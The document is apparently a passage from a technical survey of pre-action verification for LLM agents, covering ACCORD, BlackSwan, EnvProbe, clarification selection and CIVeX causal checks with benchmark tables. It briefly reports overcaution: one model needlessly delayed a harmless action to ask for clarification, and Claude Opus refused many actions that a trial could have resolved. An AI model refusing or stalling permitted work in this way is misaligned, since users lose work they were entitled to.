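The grounding agent may reject an action only if an observation conflicts with it, and it is instructed to approve if it can't tell. Declaring the task finished also counts as a write action, so the acting agent faces one last check before it stops. On ALFWorld, where the game's replies are short, the grounding agent writes a report of the current state instead of giving a verdict. The report includes details such as what the acting agent is carrying and where it hasn't looked, and the acting agent reads it before choosing its action again.

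The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks that agents completed with and without ACCORD.

| Model | Normal tasks, plain agent | Normal tasks, ACCORD | Harder tasks, plain agent | Harder tasks, ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 62.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 | 92.3 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 | 81.5 | 63.1 | 69.8 |

On ALFWorld, ACCORD raised success by 7.4 points for both GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. Self-Refine, which reviews each write action without reading anything new, lowered GPT-5-mini's scores on both benchmarks, so reviewing an action seems to help when the review uses new evidence.

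However, much of ACCORD's gain came from a simpler change, which was to tell the main agent in its prompt to explore the apps before starting and to inspect real content instead of guessing. With these instructions and no grounding agent, GPT-5-mini completed 72.0% of normal tasks and 60.4% of harder ones. Pausing before each write to use the grounding agent added 6.0 points on normal tasks and only 2.2 on harder ones.

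On its own, the instruction to explore first slightly lowered completion on normal tasks, from 63.7% to 61.9%. At the start of a task, the agent doesn't know which facts it will need for later actions, and those it happens to find may be far back in the history by the time it needs them.

### How a wrong action passes every check

ACCORD's prompt contains a worked example much like the dinner bill. A user wants to split $120 equally with three friends, and the agent is about to send $50. The grounding agent works out that each share is $30 and rejects the payment. The same check would approve four $30 requests even if one of the four guests never came, because the arithmetic is right and the invitation lists four people.

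A little probability shows what such checks are worth. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, and d the chance that a check would expose the mistake if there is one. Assume that the check never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the action is wrong becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a guest cancelled. Rereading the invitation can't reveal a cancellation, so the chance stays at 10%. A search of all the guests' messages might catch 80% of cancellations, and if it finds none, the chance drops to 2.2%. A search for the word "cancel" might catch only 30%, and if it finds none, the chance drops only to 7.2%. An agent should gain more confidence in an action from a passed check if the check was more likely to expose a mistake.

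Language models tend to choose checks that are unlikely to turn up evidence against their own guesses. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, showed this with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. Wason's numbers were 2, 4 and 6, and his rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A player who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 hears "yes" and keeps the wrong guess. Trying 1, 2, 3 also gets a "yes", which refutes the guess because those numbers fit the hidden rule without going up by two.

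The experiment had eleven set-ups, because three of the models played both with and without written thinking. Each game lasted up to 45 turns. In every set-up, the model proposed more numbers that fitted its current guess than numbers that didn't. With written thinking, Qwen3-32B proposed about seven numbers that fitted its guess for each one that didn't. Models that more often proposed numbers that didn't fit their guesses also tended to find more of the hidden rules.

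Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists developed for people. With one, the player chooses three numbers that are the opposite of the previous three in some respect. With the other, the player works out two complementary rules at once. In the six set-ups with written thinking, the prompts raised the average share of rules found from 42% to 56%. Results without written thinking were mixed. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved only from 73% to 78%, so newer models may have less to gain.

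Testing an example that fits the guess can still show that the guess is wrong. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "even numbers going up by two", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but gets a "no". Such refutations are rare in this experiment because the hidden rules were mostly broad. ACCORD's checks can refute an action in the same way, for instance when the agent looks up a recipient to confirm the name and finds a different person.

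### Listing the falsifiers first

Oh and colleagues built a system, BlackSwan, that looks for evidence against each write action. Its name comes from an example by the philosopher Karl Popper. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes it. On the dinner bill, its stages would go like this:

1. Expect. The agent has drafted code that sends four requests for $30. Before the code runs, the model writes down what it should accomplish, which is that everyone who came to dinner receives a request for an equal share. The claim covers only this action, so that unfinished work elsewhere in the task doesn't count against it.
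2. Suspect. A program lists the variables and API calls in the code, including optional settings that the code leaves at their defaults. The model then writes up to five ways in which its claim could be false, and names the element of the code that each one concerns. For the list of recipients, it might write that a guest may have cancelled after the invitation went out, in which case there should be a message about it. For the amount, it might write that someone may have paid a share already, in which case the payment app should show a transfer.
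3. Test. The list of suspicions is now fixed. The model looks through the history and makes up to 50 read-only checks, then has to mark each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred. It searches the guests' messages, finds the cancellation and confirms the first suspicion.
4. Act on the verdicts. One confirmed suspicion is enough to withhold the action. The agent drafts a replacement with the evidence in view, this time asking three guests for $40, and the new draft goes through the same stages.

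The prompt for the second stage suggests five kinds of mistake to look for:

- The action affects the wrong objects.
- It covers only some of the objects that the task names.
- It uses a wrong value or the wrong operation.
- Something already in the environment, such as an item left in a cart, changes what the action does.
- The task's wording asks for something that the code leaves out.

If S is the list of suspicions and v(s) is the verdict on suspicion s, the decision rule is

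run the action if v(s) is "dismissed" or "deferred" for every s in S;

withhold the action if v(s) is "confirmed" for at least one s in S.

A deferred suspicion is one that no available read-only check can settle, usually because it depends on what happens when the action runs, such as whether the network fails halfway through a request. Deferred suspicions don't block an action, because the agent can always imagine a network failure and would never act. The drawback is that a deferred suspicion may turn out to be true. BlackSwan also limits the agent to three new drafts per step, and the last draft runs even if a suspicion against it still stands.

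A check on proposed actions can't catch a necessary action that the agent never proposes. So when the agent tries to end the task, BlackSwan prompts the model to suggest which parts of the task may still be undone, rather than what could be wrong with the code. The model then tests those suspicions in the same way.

These checks are observations rather than causal interventions. When the agent searches the guests' messages, it doesn't set any variable to a new value. The counterfactual reasoning comes before the search, when the model supposes that its action is wrong and works out what it would then expect to see. The agent then compares that prediction with what it finds. By reading the messages, it can therefore find out whether a guest has cancelled, but not how the guests will respond to a request.

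### How the two kinds of check compare

Two AppWorld tasks show how the direction of a check can change the result. In the first, a user wants the agent to disable alarms for work meetings that coworkers have cancelled by email. Both ACCORD and BlackSwan searched the mailbox for "cancel meeting", found two cancellations and proposed deleting an alarm. Both systems then detected that the user had asked to disable the alarms rather than delete them, and the agents corrected the code.

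A third cancellation was in an email with the subject "Skip this time?" and the text "Cannot make it." ACCORD's grounding agent checked for missed emails by searching for "cancel", found the same two cancellations, and let the agent finish. BlackSwan listed the possibility that someone had cancelled without using that word, searched for phrases such as "cannot make", and found the third email.

In the second task, the user asks whether they have returned a crescent wrench this month or last. Both agents searched the names of returned products for "crescent wrench", found none and proposed answering "no". ACCORD's grounding agent then found one returned wrench, a "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench", and approved the answer because the name didn't include "crescent". BlackSwan also saw this wrench, but suspected that it was a crescent wrench, which would make "no" wrong. It looked the product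 up in the shop's catalogue, which listed it as a crescent wrench, and changed the answer to "yes".

Oh and colleagues picked these two cases, and each system ran them once, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how common it is. The next table gives the percentage of all AppWorld tasks completed with Qwen3.5-27B, averaged over three runs. "Thinking" means the model reasons in writing before it answers. ACE gives the agent a playbook of advice drawn from training tasks.

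| Agent | Normal tasks, thinking on | Harder tasks, thinking on | Normal tasks, thinking off | Harder tasks, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 72.4 | 58.4 | 70.0 | 48.0 |
| ACE | 80.2 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 56.3 |
| ACCORD, rebuilt | 79.4 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 55.0 |
| BlackSwan | 88.3 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 81.5 |

With thinking on, BlackSwan completed 84.7% of the harder tasks. The best baseline in the main comparison is ACCORD, at the 69.8% that Jiang and colleagues published. Jiang and colleagues had released no code, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt ACCORD from its description. Their version completed 63.5% of the harder tasks with one worked demonstration in the prompt and 71.9% with three. The three-demonstration result reduces BlackSwan's lead from about 15 points to about 13, which is still large. BlackSwan costs roughly nine times as much as the plain agent.

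BlackSwan depends much less on demonstrations. With thinking off and no demonstrations, its completion rate on the harder tasks was 9.3 percentage points higher than that of the best baseline with three demonstrations. With thinking on, its completion rate was only 3.6 points lower on the harder tasks than on the normal ones, while the other systems' rates fell by at least 11.7 points. The harder tasks involve apps that don't appear in the training tasks. This is a problem for ACE's playbook, but less of one for BlackSwan because it inspects whatever app it is using.

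In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, none of the reads made during its checks reached the app where the mistake was, compared with 11.3% of BlackSwan's failures. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the burden of proof, because ACCORD needs a reason to stop an action, while BlackSwan requires the action to survive an attempt to refute it. But BlackSwan, like ACCORD, runs an action when a doubt remains unsettled, so their defaults are more similar than this explanation suggests. BlackSwan's requirement to give a verdict on every listed suspicion probably matters more.

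BlackSwan also helped other models on the harder AppWorld tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, this time from one run each.

| Model | Plain agent | ACCORD, rebuilt | BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2 | 8.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 34.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5 | 76.7 | 83.5 |

ACCORD clearly helped only MiniMax M2.7. Its losses with the other models are small enough here that some could be due to chance, but Qwen3-4B also fell from 23.2% to 14.9% on the normal tasks. ACCORD helped every model in Jiang and colleagues' own tests, so its value may depend on the model or on prompt details that the rebuilt version doesn't reproduce.

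On WebShop, the simulated online store, BlackSwan raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%. The best earlier system in the comparison, Harness-R1, reached 42.0%. BlackSwan's prompts for this benchmark also include hints about how the shop works, such as that every product a task asks for is in the catalogue, so some of the gain may come from those hints. On ALFWorld, the plain agent already succeeded 98.8% of the time with this set-up, which left almost no room for improvement.

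### Why the suspicions have to come first

BlackSwan differs from ACCORD in many details, so comparing the two can't show whether looking for contrary evidence is what helps. Oh and colleagues therefore varied two features of BlackSwan separately. The check asked either how the action could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right. And the model either wrote its list of points before testing them or formed them in its head as it went along. These are the completion rates on the harder AppWorld tasks with thinking off:

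| What the check asks | Points written down first | Points formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could the action be wrong? | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Asking how the action could be wrong, rather than asking about requirements, added 5.6 points when the model wrote its suspicions or requirements down first, and 0.1 points when it didn't. Writing the answers down added 8.9 points for suspicions and 3.4 for requirements.

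A likely explanation is that a model can choose doubts to suit the evidence when it raises and checks them in one step. It tends to raise doubts that look easy to settle. For example, just after reading the invitation, it may check whether the names there match those in the code, and find that they do. It can also drop an awkward doubt, or reword it once the first search finds nothing. A prompt to look for mistakes then leads to much the same reading as a prompt to confirm the action.

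A written list prevents this. The model names what would count against the action before it searches, and must then judge each item. Scientists preregister their hypotheses for the same reason. Listing requirements helps less, probably because a list of things that must be true tends to repeat what the agent already believes. For example, "The recipients are the people on the invitation" is easy to write down and check, but useless as a test of the action.

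The weakest of the four versions in the table still completed 72.6% of the tasks, compared with 48.0% for the plain agent, so most of BlackSwan's advantage doesn't depend on asking how an action could be wrong. Other parts of the system probably contribute a good deal, such as making the agent read an operation's documentation before using it and match the wording of the task to the operations that each app offers. Having any check at all before a write action may account for much of the remaining advantage.

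### Choosing which beliefs to check

BlackSwan allows up to 50 reads per check, but some environments charge for looking. In a household game, examining a drawer uses up a turn. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, study how an agent should spend a limited number of checks. Their system, EnvProbe, keeps a table of beliefs about the environment, such as where an object is or whether a tool is available. At each step, it gives every belief i a score:

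ρᵢ = cᵢ + dᵢ + sᵢ + uᵢ.

- cᵢ is the importance of the belief to the task, as a share of the most important belief's weight.
- dᵢ is how directly the next action depends on it, from 0 to 1.
- sᵢ is how long ago the agent last checked it, rising from 0 to 1 over ten steps.
- uᵢ is how unsure the model reports being, or 1 minus its stated confidence.

If the highest score reaches a threshold and the agent has checks left, it looks up the true value, corrects the belief and plans again. Otherwise it carries out its action.

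The dinner bill can be scored with invented numbers. The belief that the invitation lists the people who came matters a lot and the payment depends on it directly, so c = 1 and d = 1. The agent last looked six steps ago (s = 0.6) and feels sure (u = 0.1), so the total is 2.7. A belief about the restaurant's address might have c = 0.1, d = 0, s = 1 and u = 0.6, for a total of 1.7. EnvProbe would therefore check the guest list, whereas an agent that checks whatever it feels least sure about would look up the address.

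Checking by uncertainty alone has a built-in limit. If E is the set of wrong beliefs and C is the subset that the model holds too confidently to check, the share of wrong beliefs that it can find is at most

1 − |C| / |E|.

If an agent checks only the beliefs it is unsure of, and it is confident in seven of its ten wrong beliefs, it can find no more than three of them. Confident mistakes are also the most likely to lead straight to a write action, since the agent sees no reason to hesitate.

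Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini in three small simulated worlds that change while the agent works. One is about tools that depend on one another, and the other two are about object locations and routes between places. Their main measure is the share of the agent's beliefs that are true at the end. In the tool world, this was 43.1% with EnvProbe and 31.3% for an agent that checked at regular intervals. In the other two worlds, it was 34.1% and 30.3%.

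Importance and dependency did most of the work. In the tool world, final accuracy fell to 27.1% without the first and 31.0% without the second. Removing the model's reported uncertainty raised it to 48.8%. But task success then fell from 20.5% to 8.2%, because an agent that keeps checking has fewer steps left for the task. Song and Cai express this as a bound. If an agent has H steps, spends P of them on checks, and needs K useful actions, and if each action is useful with probability at most η, then

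P(success) ≤ η(H − P) / K.

With 30 steps, 12 useful actions to complete and η = 0.6, the bound on the chance of success is above 1 if the agent never checks, so it has no effect. With 15 checks, the chance of success is at most 75% unless the checks also make the remaining actions more useful. In the location and route worlds, scoring by importance and dependency alone gave the highest accuracy and task success, so leaving uncertainty out of the score doesn't always hurt performance.

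The evidence for EnvProbe is weaker than these figures suggest. The program that scored individual checks counted none of EnvProbe's as useful in the tool world, where EnvProbe improved accuracy most. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations of the scoring program, but it makes the improvement hard to interpret. In the object world, checks guided by the model's reported uncertainty corrected wrong beliefs more than twice as often as EnvProbe's did with the same budget. The model is also small and old, and a stronger one may estimate its own uncertainty better.

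Still, checking what the next action depends on is a simple rule that is easy to justify, and BlackSwan applies a strict form of it. For every suspicion about a write action, the model has to name an element of the code waiting to run, so it doesn't look into errors that couldn't affect the action.

### Questions that only the user can answer

Some doubts remain however much the agent reads. Suppose it has found the cancellation and knows that three guests came, but not whether the user counts as one of the attendees. If the user counts, the bill splits four ways and each guest owes $30; otherwise each guest owes $40. The messages and receipts may not contain the answer, because it depends on what the user meant.

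BlackSwan handles such cases poorly. It instructs the agent to defer any suspicion based only on a different reading of the task's wording, so the action can run on the agent's first interpretation. Oh and colleagues also warn that the same doubt may return with each new draft and add to the cost. They suggest treating a recurring doubt as a sign that the agent should ask the user.

Agents seldom ask for clarification without such a prompt. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five tasks whose instructions use ambiguous verbs, such as "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it. None of the models pointed out the ambiguity to the user. In another case, a model delayed a harmless action by asking for clarification it didn't need. *AM-Bench* (2026) also finds that agents seldom ask for clarification when a task's constraints are unclear, and that they then comply with the constraints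 less well. It advises users to state in advance which data an agent may open and which changes need approval, but it hasn't tested this advice.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that decides whether to ask the user, read the environment or act. In the paper's example, a customer wants to move to a later flight. An agent that only asks questions asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. An agent that only reads finds the available flights but books the wrong one, because it never asks what the customer means by "later".

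Their system has a model propose K interpretations of the user's goal and estimate the probabilities of the next action under each one, written pₖ. If p̄ is the average of these distributions and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, then

- uncertainty about the user's goal = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ);
- uncertainty about the world = (1/K) Σ H(pₖ).

Uncertainty about the user's goal is large when different interpretations of the request lead to different actions. Uncertainty about the action is large when the agent wouldn't know what to do even if it knew the goal. If uncertainty about the goal passes a threshold, the agent asks the user. If only uncertainty about the action does, the agent makes a read-only check. Otherwise it acts.

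Before the dinner agent reads the messages, it has two interpretations, one that counts the user and one that doesn't. Suppose it thinks three or four guests are equally likely under each. There are then four different sets of payment requests, each with probability 1/4, so H(p̄) is 2 bits. Under either interpretation, two of those sets remain possible, which leaves 1 bit. The agent therefore has 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal and 1 bit about the world. It asks the user first, then reads the messages to find out how many guests there were. The order matters in general because the user's answer can change what the agent needs to look up.

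Li and colleagues examined 19,022 steps in simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The missing information was in the environment in 89.1% of them and had to come from the user in the other 10.9%. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the plain agent succeeded on 17.4% of tasks. The rate rose to 22.9% when it could only read, 25.2% when it could only ask, and 28.2% when the system chose between the two. Asking helped more than reading even though it was needed less often, perhaps because a wrong guess about the user's goal can spoil every later step.

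An agent that could only read did well on the airline tasks, at 30.0%, but scored 15.7% on the shop tasks, slightly below the plain agent's 16.8%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so a difference of a few points there means little. Choosing between the two sources also helped a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose score rose from 37.1% to 48.2%. A language model played the customer in all these tests, so they don't show how many questions a real customer would tolerate.

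## Estimating an action's effect from past records, and running a trial when they cannot settle it

A read-only check shows the current state, but some hypotheses are about what an action will do. Suppose an agent that manages a company's database wants to add an index, a sorted list that helps the database find rows quickly. An index can also slow the database down, because it has to be updated whenever someone changes the table. Reading the table won't show which effect will be larger, but the company may have records of how fast its tables responded with and without indexes.

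Such records can point the wrong way. In the invented figures below, engineers added indexes mostly to tables on new servers.

| Server | Tables with an index | Their average response | Tables without an index | Their average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 80 | 12 ms | 20 | 10 ms |
| Old | 20 | 32 ms | 80 | 30 ms |

Overall, tables with an index respond in 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 32 = 16 ms, and tables without one in 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 ms. An agent that trusts this comparison expects an index to save 10 ms. Yet on either kind of server, the tables with an index are 2 ms slower. The server is a confounder, because it affected both where engineers added indexes and how fast the tables ran. If it is the only confounder, an agent that adds indexes everywhere will slow the tables down.

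### When records can answer the question

The agent needs to know the effect of the action,

θ = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)],

where T is 1 if the agent takes the action, Y is the outcome and E is an average. This effect is identifiable if a causal graph and the recorded variables together determine it. In the graph, a two-headed arrow between T and Y stands for a common cause that nobody recorded.

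The usual way to identify an effect is backdoor adjustment, the weighted average used earlier to correct the drug's survival figure. A backdoor route is a path between T and Y that starts with an arrow into T, such as index ← server → response time. The analyst looks for recorded variables that block every such route and that the action doesn't affect. Comparing tables within each kind of server and weighting the two kinds equally gives the correct figures, 22 ms with an index and 20 ms without. If nobody recorded the server, its influence appears in the graph as a two-headed arrow between index and response time, and no adjustment can block that route.

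Other methods sometimes work where backdoor adjustment fails. Frontdoor adjustment, for example, uses a recorded variable through which the action has its whole effect. The most general method is a set of rules called the do-calculus. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these rules are complete, so if they can't derive an effect from a graph and the available data, no other method can.

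### From a proposed action to a verdict

Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, describes a verifier that runs this kind of analysis before each write action. People give it a causal graph in advance, and it takes that graph as correct. It works in four steps:

1. Screen the action. Read-only checks run at once, and the verifier rejects malformed or forbidden calls.
2. Write the action as a causal query, E[Y | do(T = t)], and note its cost c and whether anyone can undo it.
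3. Search the graph for a backdoor or frontdoor adjustment that identifies the effect.
4. If there is one, estimate the effect from the records and compute a lower confidence bound, a value that the true effect should fall below no more than 5% of the time.

With a standard regression, the bound is

lower bound = θ̂ − 1.645 × standard error,

where θ̂ is the estimate. The verifier then returns one of these verdicts:

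- **Execute**, if the effect is identifiable, the lower bound is at least zero and the cost is within a set limit.
- **Reject**, if the effect is identifiable but the bound or the cost fails.
- **Experiment**, if the effect is not identifiable but the action is reversible and cheap enough to try.
- **Abstain**, if the effect is not identifiable and a trial is too costly or impossible to undo.

An approved action gets a certificate that lists the graph, the assumptions, the estimate, the bound and a digital fingerprint of the data, so that an auditor can repeat the decision.

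In Rovai's example, an agent proposes a database index, and Y is the number of milliseconds the index saves. The graph contains two confounders, query volume and write volume, and the records include both. Regression gives an estimate of 3.10 with a lower bound of 2.85, so the standard error is about 0.15. The cost is 0.05 and the limit is 0.5, so the verdict is "execute".

Suppose the graph also has a two-headed arrow between the index and the time saved, because engineers favoured new servers when adding indexes and nobody logged which server each table was on. The regression would still give 3.10 and 2.85. But the bound allows only for chance variation in the sample, and the unrecorded server could bias the estimate by any amount, so CIVeX disregards the estimate. An index is easy to remove, so the verdict becomes "experiment". For an irreversible action, such as deleting old logs, it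 would be "abstain". After a trial that assigns the index to tables at random, CIVeX drops the two-headed arrow and estimates the effect again from the trial's data.

"Reject" covers doubtful actions as well as harmful ones. If the estimate were 3.10 with a standard error of 2, the bound would be −0.19 and CIVeX would reject an index that probably helps. A trial could settle whether it does, but the rules call for one only when the effect is unidentifiable given the graph.

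### What the two propositions guarantee

Rovai's first proposition is about a verifier that approves an action whenever past outcomes were better with it than without it. Let p be the share of cases in which the action is harmful but looks good in this comparison. The verifier falsely accepts the action in at least a share p of cases, and its expected loss over H cases is at least p × H × the average harm in the misleading cases. The proof assumes that the cases are independent and that an action in one case doesn't affect the outcome in another. The result follows almost directly from the definition of p, so its practical importance depends on how large p is in real logs.

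The second proposition limits CIVeX's own mistakes:

P(CIVeX approves the action and θ < 0) ≤ α,

where α is 5% for a 95% bound. If CIVeX approves a harmful action, the bound is at or above zero while the true effect is below it, and a valid bound errs in this way at most 5% of the time. The proof needs four assumptions:

- An action in one case doesn't affect the outcome in another.
- The causal graph is correct.
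- For every combination of the adjustment variables, both taking and not taking the action have some chance of occurring.
- The estimate approaches the true effect as the data grow, and the confidence bound is as reliable as stated.

The limit is on harmful approvals as a share of all proposed actions, including those that CIVeX refuses. Among 1,000 proposals, it permits up to 50 harmful approvals. If CIVeX approved only 100 of the 1,000 proposals, half of its approvals could be harmful without breaking the limit. Rovai sometimes describes the result as a limit on the share of approved actions that do harm, but the proposition doesn't support that stronger claim.

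### Results on Causal-ToolBench

To test CIVeX, Rovai built Causal-ToolBench, a set of 1,890 simulated decisions about database indexes, service restarts, data migrations, caches, log retention and Git branches. Roughly half of the actions of each kind are harmful, so a verifier can't succeed by judging an action by its name. The 1,050 moderately confounded cases have at most a weak hidden confounder. In the 840 adversarial cases, a strong hidden confounder makes harmful actions look good in the logs and good actions look harmful.

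Approving an action scores its effect, positive or negative, minus 0.05. Refusing a harmful action scores the size of its effect, while refusing a good one subtracts 30% of the effect's size. A verifier that refuses everything therefore scores well above zero. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of right decisions, and the score is the average per case.

| Verifier | False acceptances, moderate (%) | Accuracy, moderate (%) | False acceptances, adversarial (%) | Accuracy, adversarial (%) | Score, adversarial |
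|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true effect | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0.0 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 2.23 |
| Claude Opus, with reasoning | 0.2 | 79.7 | 0.0 | 65.2 | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet, with reasoning | 2.3 | 76.2 | 1.0 | 72.2 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus, one-word answer | 5.7 | 71.1 | 10.2 | 74.6 | 1.57 |
| Follows the trend in the logs | 0.0 | 100.0 | 28.3 | 24.0 | −0.27 |
| Refuses everything | 0.0 | 50.3 | 0.0 | 45.5 | 0.99 |

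CIVeX made no false acceptances in the 1,890 cases. With moderate confounding, however, it refused many good actions, while following the logs was right every time.

The language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, received the same graph as CIVeX, along with the adjusted estimate and its confidence interval. The longer prompt also told them to approve an action only if the interval's lower bound was at least zero. They mostly had to notice a two-headed arrow in the graph and compare a number with zero, yet Sonnet approved some harmful actions. Opus approved none in the adversarial cases, but it was too cautious and refused to act in 35% of the cases that CIVeX resolved correctly through a trial.

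Rovai describes CIVeX as the only practical method that scored better than refusing every action and made no false acceptances under adversarial confounding. The table shows that Opus with reasoning did so too, although the budget ran out after five of its seven batches. Newer models would probably do better, but a program that the agent can call is the natural choice for a check this mechanical.

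### How much depends on the trial

CIVeX's success in the adversarial cases comes entirely from the trials. When Rovai replaced every "experiment" verdict with "abstain", the score fell from 2.23 to 0.99, the same as refusing everything. With moderate confounding, the version without trials still scored 2.04, against 1.43 for refusing everything, so estimates from records were useful when hidden confounding was weaker.

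The benchmark's trials are ideal because, where one is available, the program immediately supplies new data in which the action is assigned at random and nothing else has changed. The penalty for running a trial is 0.05, while an action's typical effect is between 2 and 3.5. CIVeX's contribution is detecting when a trial is needed, and the adversarial result mainly confirms that a large, perfect randomised trial finds the correct sign of the effect.

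Real trials of database indexes take far more resources. In *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 for index advice five times per query, built the indexes and timed the results. With the best of the five suggestions, 31% of single queries ran at least 20% faster than with the indexes chosen by Microsoft's standard tuning tool. But the advice varied widely between attempts, and some of it severely slowed queries. The researchers conclude that such advice needs to be validated, but warn that building indexes and running the workload can be resource-intensive and disruptive.

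A copy of the environment can make it easier to validate an action. *AIM* (2026) describes an automated index manager that can try its changes on a temporary clone of the database, using replayed traffic. The replay sends the same queries to the clone, so differences between servers or customers can't explain the result, even though the test isn't a randomised trial. A separate program then monitors the live system and flags an index for removal if queries start to use more processor time.

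An agent's own past actions count as a trial only if the agent chose them independently of their usual causes, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). If an agent adds indexes wherever it sees heavy traffic, traffic confounds its records just as an engineer's preferences would.

### Tests on children's health and clothing clicks

Rovai also tested CIVeX on IHDP, a dataset based on a real trial of support for premature babies with low birth weight. Across 7,470 decisions about whether to give the support, CIVeX was right 99.8% of the time and made 10 false acceptances. Giving it to everyone would have been wrong in 487 cases. The version of CIVeX without trials made the same number of false acceptances and was right 94.7% of the time. The full version was more accurate because its "experiments" looked up the true effect.

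IHDP also leaves out hidden confounding, the problem CIVeX is meant to solve. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021) explains that the benchmark's creators removed the treated children of nonwhite mothers to make the treated and control groups differ, then simulated the outcomes. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) notes that the simulation uses only the recorded features, so no confounder is hidden. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) uses a harder version that withholds the mother's marital status from the estimator, though it still affects the outcome. Rovai did not test CIVeX on that version.

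The other dataset comes from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop that recommended some items at random and others with a learning algorithm for a week. Using only the algorithm's records, CIVeX had to approve items whose click rate under random recommendation was above average. It classified 27 of 48 items correctly and wrongly approved none. A simple rule based on raw click rates also classified 27 correctly, but half of its 16 approvals were wrong.

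These figures imply that CIVeX approved nothing. The simple rule correctly approved 8 items and wrongly approved 8, so its other 19 right answers were refusals of bad items. Adding the 8 it wrongly approved gives 27 bad items, so refusing everything would have produced 27 right answers, the same number CIVeX got.

The ground truth is also weak. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) reports a click rate of 0.35% under random recommendation. The small sample that Rovai used has 10,000 random recommendations, so it should contain about 35 clicks spread over 80 items. An item could count as good because of a single click. The full dataset has about 1.4 million random recommendations and would make a much better test.

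### What happens when the graph is wrong

All of CIVeX's guarantees depend on the graph, so Rovai tested it with a less complete one. The test removed known confounders from the records and replaced them in the graph with a two-headed arrow, which marks hidden confounding. CIVeX still made no false acceptances, but its share of correct approvals fell from 32.4% to 17.9%. The graph in this test was still accurate, because the arrow showed that hidden confounding existed, and CIVeX responds to such an arrow by running trials or abstaining. The dangerous mistake is to leave a confounder out of both the records and the graph.

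Four months later, *Who Verifies the Graph?* (Rovai, 2026) tested that mistake by using the same adversarial generator and deleting only the two-headed arrow. CIVeX's false acceptances rose from zero to 15.3% of all cases, and 91% of the actions it approved were harmful. Its score fell from 2.27 to 0.35, below the 0.98 for refusing everything. The certificates did not reveal the error, because each was correct for the graph it listed.

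The damage depended on how strong the hidden confounder was. At half the benchmark's usual strength or less, leaving out the arrow did no harm and avoided unnecessary trials. At slightly more than the usual strength, every approved action was harmful. An operator can't tell from the records which case applies.

Reversing one arrow in the graph was even worse. Suppose a good action directly lowers the outcome by 0.8 but raises it by 3.3 through an intermediate variable, for a total effect of +2.5. If the graph wrongly shows that variable as a cause of the action, CIVeX adjusts for it, finds only the direct effect of −0.8 and rejects the action. A harmful action with a direct effect of +1.0 and an indirect effect of −3.0 looks beneficial for the same reason. With this error, 48.9% of cases were false acceptances and CIVeX approved no good actions. Rovai designed these cases so that the direct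 and total effects always had opposite signs, and doesn't estimate how common such errors are in practice.

Evidence from advertising suggests that production logs often lack important confounders. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, compared 663 randomised trials on Facebook with estimates from ordinary campaign records, adjusted for more than 5,000 features of each user. In the trials, the ads raised three kinds of outcome, from viewing a page to buying something, by medians of 29%, 18% and 5%. The better of two adjustment methods gave 83%, 58% and 24%. Gordon and colleagues attribute the gap to missing data, because Facebook chooses who sees an ad using details that it doesn't keep. A company's logs may likewise omit an engineer's reasons for adding an index. CIVeX needs only the sign of an effect, but a bias this large could easily make a useless action look good.

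A language model could draw the graph, but it would make mistakes too. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested a strong model on 174 causal questions from published research and textbooks. The model chose the right general method for 81% of them and specified the whole analysis correctly for 38%. A correct specification had to include enough control variables and leave out any that the action affects. Including one of those is the error behind the reversed arrow. Most of the questions come from political science, so the figures may differ for software.

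### Using trials to check the graph

Since records alone can't reveal a hidden confounder, Rovai's proposed defence also uses trials. Before CIVeX takes an action it approved from records, it runs a randomised trial and compares the trial's confidence interval with the one from the records. If they don't overlap, the graph is wrong for that action. This test caught every harmful approval in the experiments and raised two false alarms in 555 approvals when the graph was right.

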